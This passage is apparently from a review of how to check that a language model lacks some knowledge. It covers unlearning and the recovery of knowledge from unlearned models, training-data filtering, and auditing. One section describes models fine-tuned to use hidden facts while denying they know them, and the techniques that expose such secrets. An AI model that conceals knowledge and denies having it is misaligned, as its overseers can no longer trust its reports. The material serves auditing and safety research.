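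Researchers have since recovered knowledge without fine-tuning on the removed facts. *Representational Inertia* (2026) removed one direction from the hidden states of unlearned models. The researchers computed this direction from each model alone, by subtracting its average state on general questions from its average on biology questions. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from 31 to 49 percent for a model treated with RMU and from 24 to 39 percent for one treated with another method. Random changes of the same size had no effect.

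In the same study, copying hidden states from the original model into the unlearned one also restored correct answers, but these answers came from the original model. When the researchers showed the original model the answer options in a different order, the unlearned model chose the letter that was correct in the original model's order. Without this control, they could have mistaken answers copied from the original model for answers recovered from the unlearned one.

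*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) studied networks small enough to inspect completely. Fine-tuning them on unrelated material could restore erased knowledge, mainly by reversing the weight changes that had erased it. A forum report, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, found recoverable knowledge after some unlearning methods but did not confirm recovery after two others. Deeb and Roger also tested one of those two, GradDiff, and recovered facts by fine-tuning. The models and settings may have differed, but a checker who had run only the forum report's internal tests could easily have concluded that the knowledge was absent.

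A fact may also return because the model can infer it from others. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model retrained without the source as its standard. If the retrained model can still predict a fact from that source, the fact counts as "inferred", and otherwise as "unique". By this standard, an unlearned model that can still state an inferred fact hasn't necessarily kept anything from the source. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) sets a stricter standard that also requires unlearning to break the chains of related facts that lead back to the target. The retraining standard suits a publisher who wants a book removed, but someone who wants their address removed needs the stricter one, because a model that can work out the address can still reveal it.

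### Leaving the material out of training

A developer has stronger grounds for saying that a model lacks some knowledge if that knowledge was left out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with models of 6.9 billion weights, trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, 8 to 9 percent of the total. A weaker filter sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier, which could restore them. The test questions covered related but harmless biology.

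On fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing, and their general abilities didn't noticeably suffer. The researchers then fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of papers on the forbidden subjects, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but stayed below the unfiltered one. Models protected by methods applied after training lost that protection much sooner, even when fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia text, which didn't change the filtered models' scores. The filtered models' slow improvement is good evidence that they had little knowledge to recover and had to learn from the new papers.

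The filtered models could still use the information when the prompt supplied it. On 1,000 new questions, they scored close to chance without the abstract of the relevant paper, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model with it.

Deeb and Roger object that the speed of relearning is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how fast a model with no trace of the knowledge would learn. Models trained on data that excludes the knowledge help to estimate this. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia, removed biology from them in several ways, and measured how much biology text each needed to catch up with a model trained on everything.

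| How the researchers removed biology | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Also leaving out medicine, chemistry and the environment | 92 million |
| Confining biology to a few parts of the network, then deleting them | 92 million |

The unlearned model caught up about seven times as fast as models trained on little or no biology, so it had probably kept much of what it had learned. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found a similar gap for medicine. Their largest unlearned model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to catch up as a model trained with every recognised medical word or phrase blanked out.

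That filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. It scored around chance on two medical exams, and one filtered model wrote that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Removing whole documents was much less effective, producing a model that matched an unfiltered one trained with about a 30th of the computing power. One reason may be that useful fragments survive in documents about other subjects. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 picked up basic French from stray phrases in English text.

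Filters also make mistakes. According to Shilov and colleagues, O'Brien and colleagues' classifier caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. In Shilov and colleagues' own experiment with English and Spanish stories, filtering became much less effective when it missed a small share of the Spanish text. Confining Spanish to a few parts of the network and then deleting those parts was less affected by missed text, because unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the same parts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. A developer could therefore have good evidence that a model knows little medicine, but much weaker evidence that it has never seen a particular patient's record.

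### Models that deny what they know

Asking a model whether it knows something cannot replace these tests, because a model can use a fact while denying that it knows it. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to do this in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Besides the models that hid the secret word from the Taboo game, they trained some to hide the user's gender. The training data never stated the gender, but every reply in it suited a woman (or, for other models, a man), and further examples taught the models to deny knowing it. A third kind of model followed encoded instructions in the prompt and refused to reveal them.

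The researchers first confirmed that the models used their secrets. For gender, they asked questions with two possible answers, and the right one depended on whether the user was a man or a woman. The original model did no better than chance. The trained models did about as well as the original model when its prompt stated the user's gender. But when someone asked directly, one trained model replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

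A smaller model then acted as an auditor and tried to guess each secret. The most effective techniques changed the context in which the secret-keeping model was writing, so that its usual denials no longer applied. With these, the auditor was right more than 90 percent of the time for both the encoded instructions and gender, though a blind guess at gender would be right half the time. Techniques that read the model's hidden states helped less. A model can deny a secret without retrieving it, so the secret may not be in its hidden states at that moment. A checker should therefore examine the hidden states while the model is doing a task that the fact would help with.

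These secrets came from a single short round of fine-tuning, which may have made them unusually easy to expose. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models that Chinese companies had trained to avoid or misreport subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. They asked 90 questions and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts collected from an uncensored model. Across ten answers to each question, one Qwen3 model gave 26 percent of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty about unrelated subjects, it gave 73 percent. The fine-tuning data contained none of these facts, so the model must already have known them.

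The other 27 percent are harder to interpret. The model may not know them, it may still be withholding them, or they may not have come up. The researchers kept any fact that appeared in at least 3 of 20 answers from the uncensored model, and a fact at that minimum rate has a 20 percent chance of not appearing in ten answers. None of their techniques eliminated false answers, so they couldn't conclude that the model didn't know the missing facts.

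### Wording a claim of absence

In a University of Oxford news item about the filtering study, Stephen Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiments support a narrower claim, that the models scored near chance on one set of biology questions without documents to consult and still scored below an unfiltered model after a stated amount of fine-tuning. EleutherAI's blog post about the study, *Deep Ignorance*, is more careful. It describes the models as resistant to tampering rather than robust, because enough good data would probably teach them the subject.

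A supportable claim of absence names the system, the methods, the effort and the date. Suppose a developer assures a hospital that a model no longer contains its patient records. The developer could support this with an invented report such as the following:

"In December 2026 we tested version 3 of the model, without search tools, on 314 details from the deleted records. Nobody could infer these details from one another. We asked for each in ten wordings, with and without reasoning, and took 1,000 samples per wording. We then fine-tuned the model on other details from the same records, using six settings. Its best score on the 314 details was 27 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing."

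The hospital can work out how much the model might still know. The 95 percent interval around 27 percent runs from about 22 to 32 percent. If the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know, a score of 32 percent would mean it still knows roughly 9 percent of the details. The date matters because someone may later find a better recovery method, and the version matters because further fine-tuning could bring records back. The hospital would have more reason to trust the result if the developer had also hidden invented records in a copy of the model and recovered them with the same methods.
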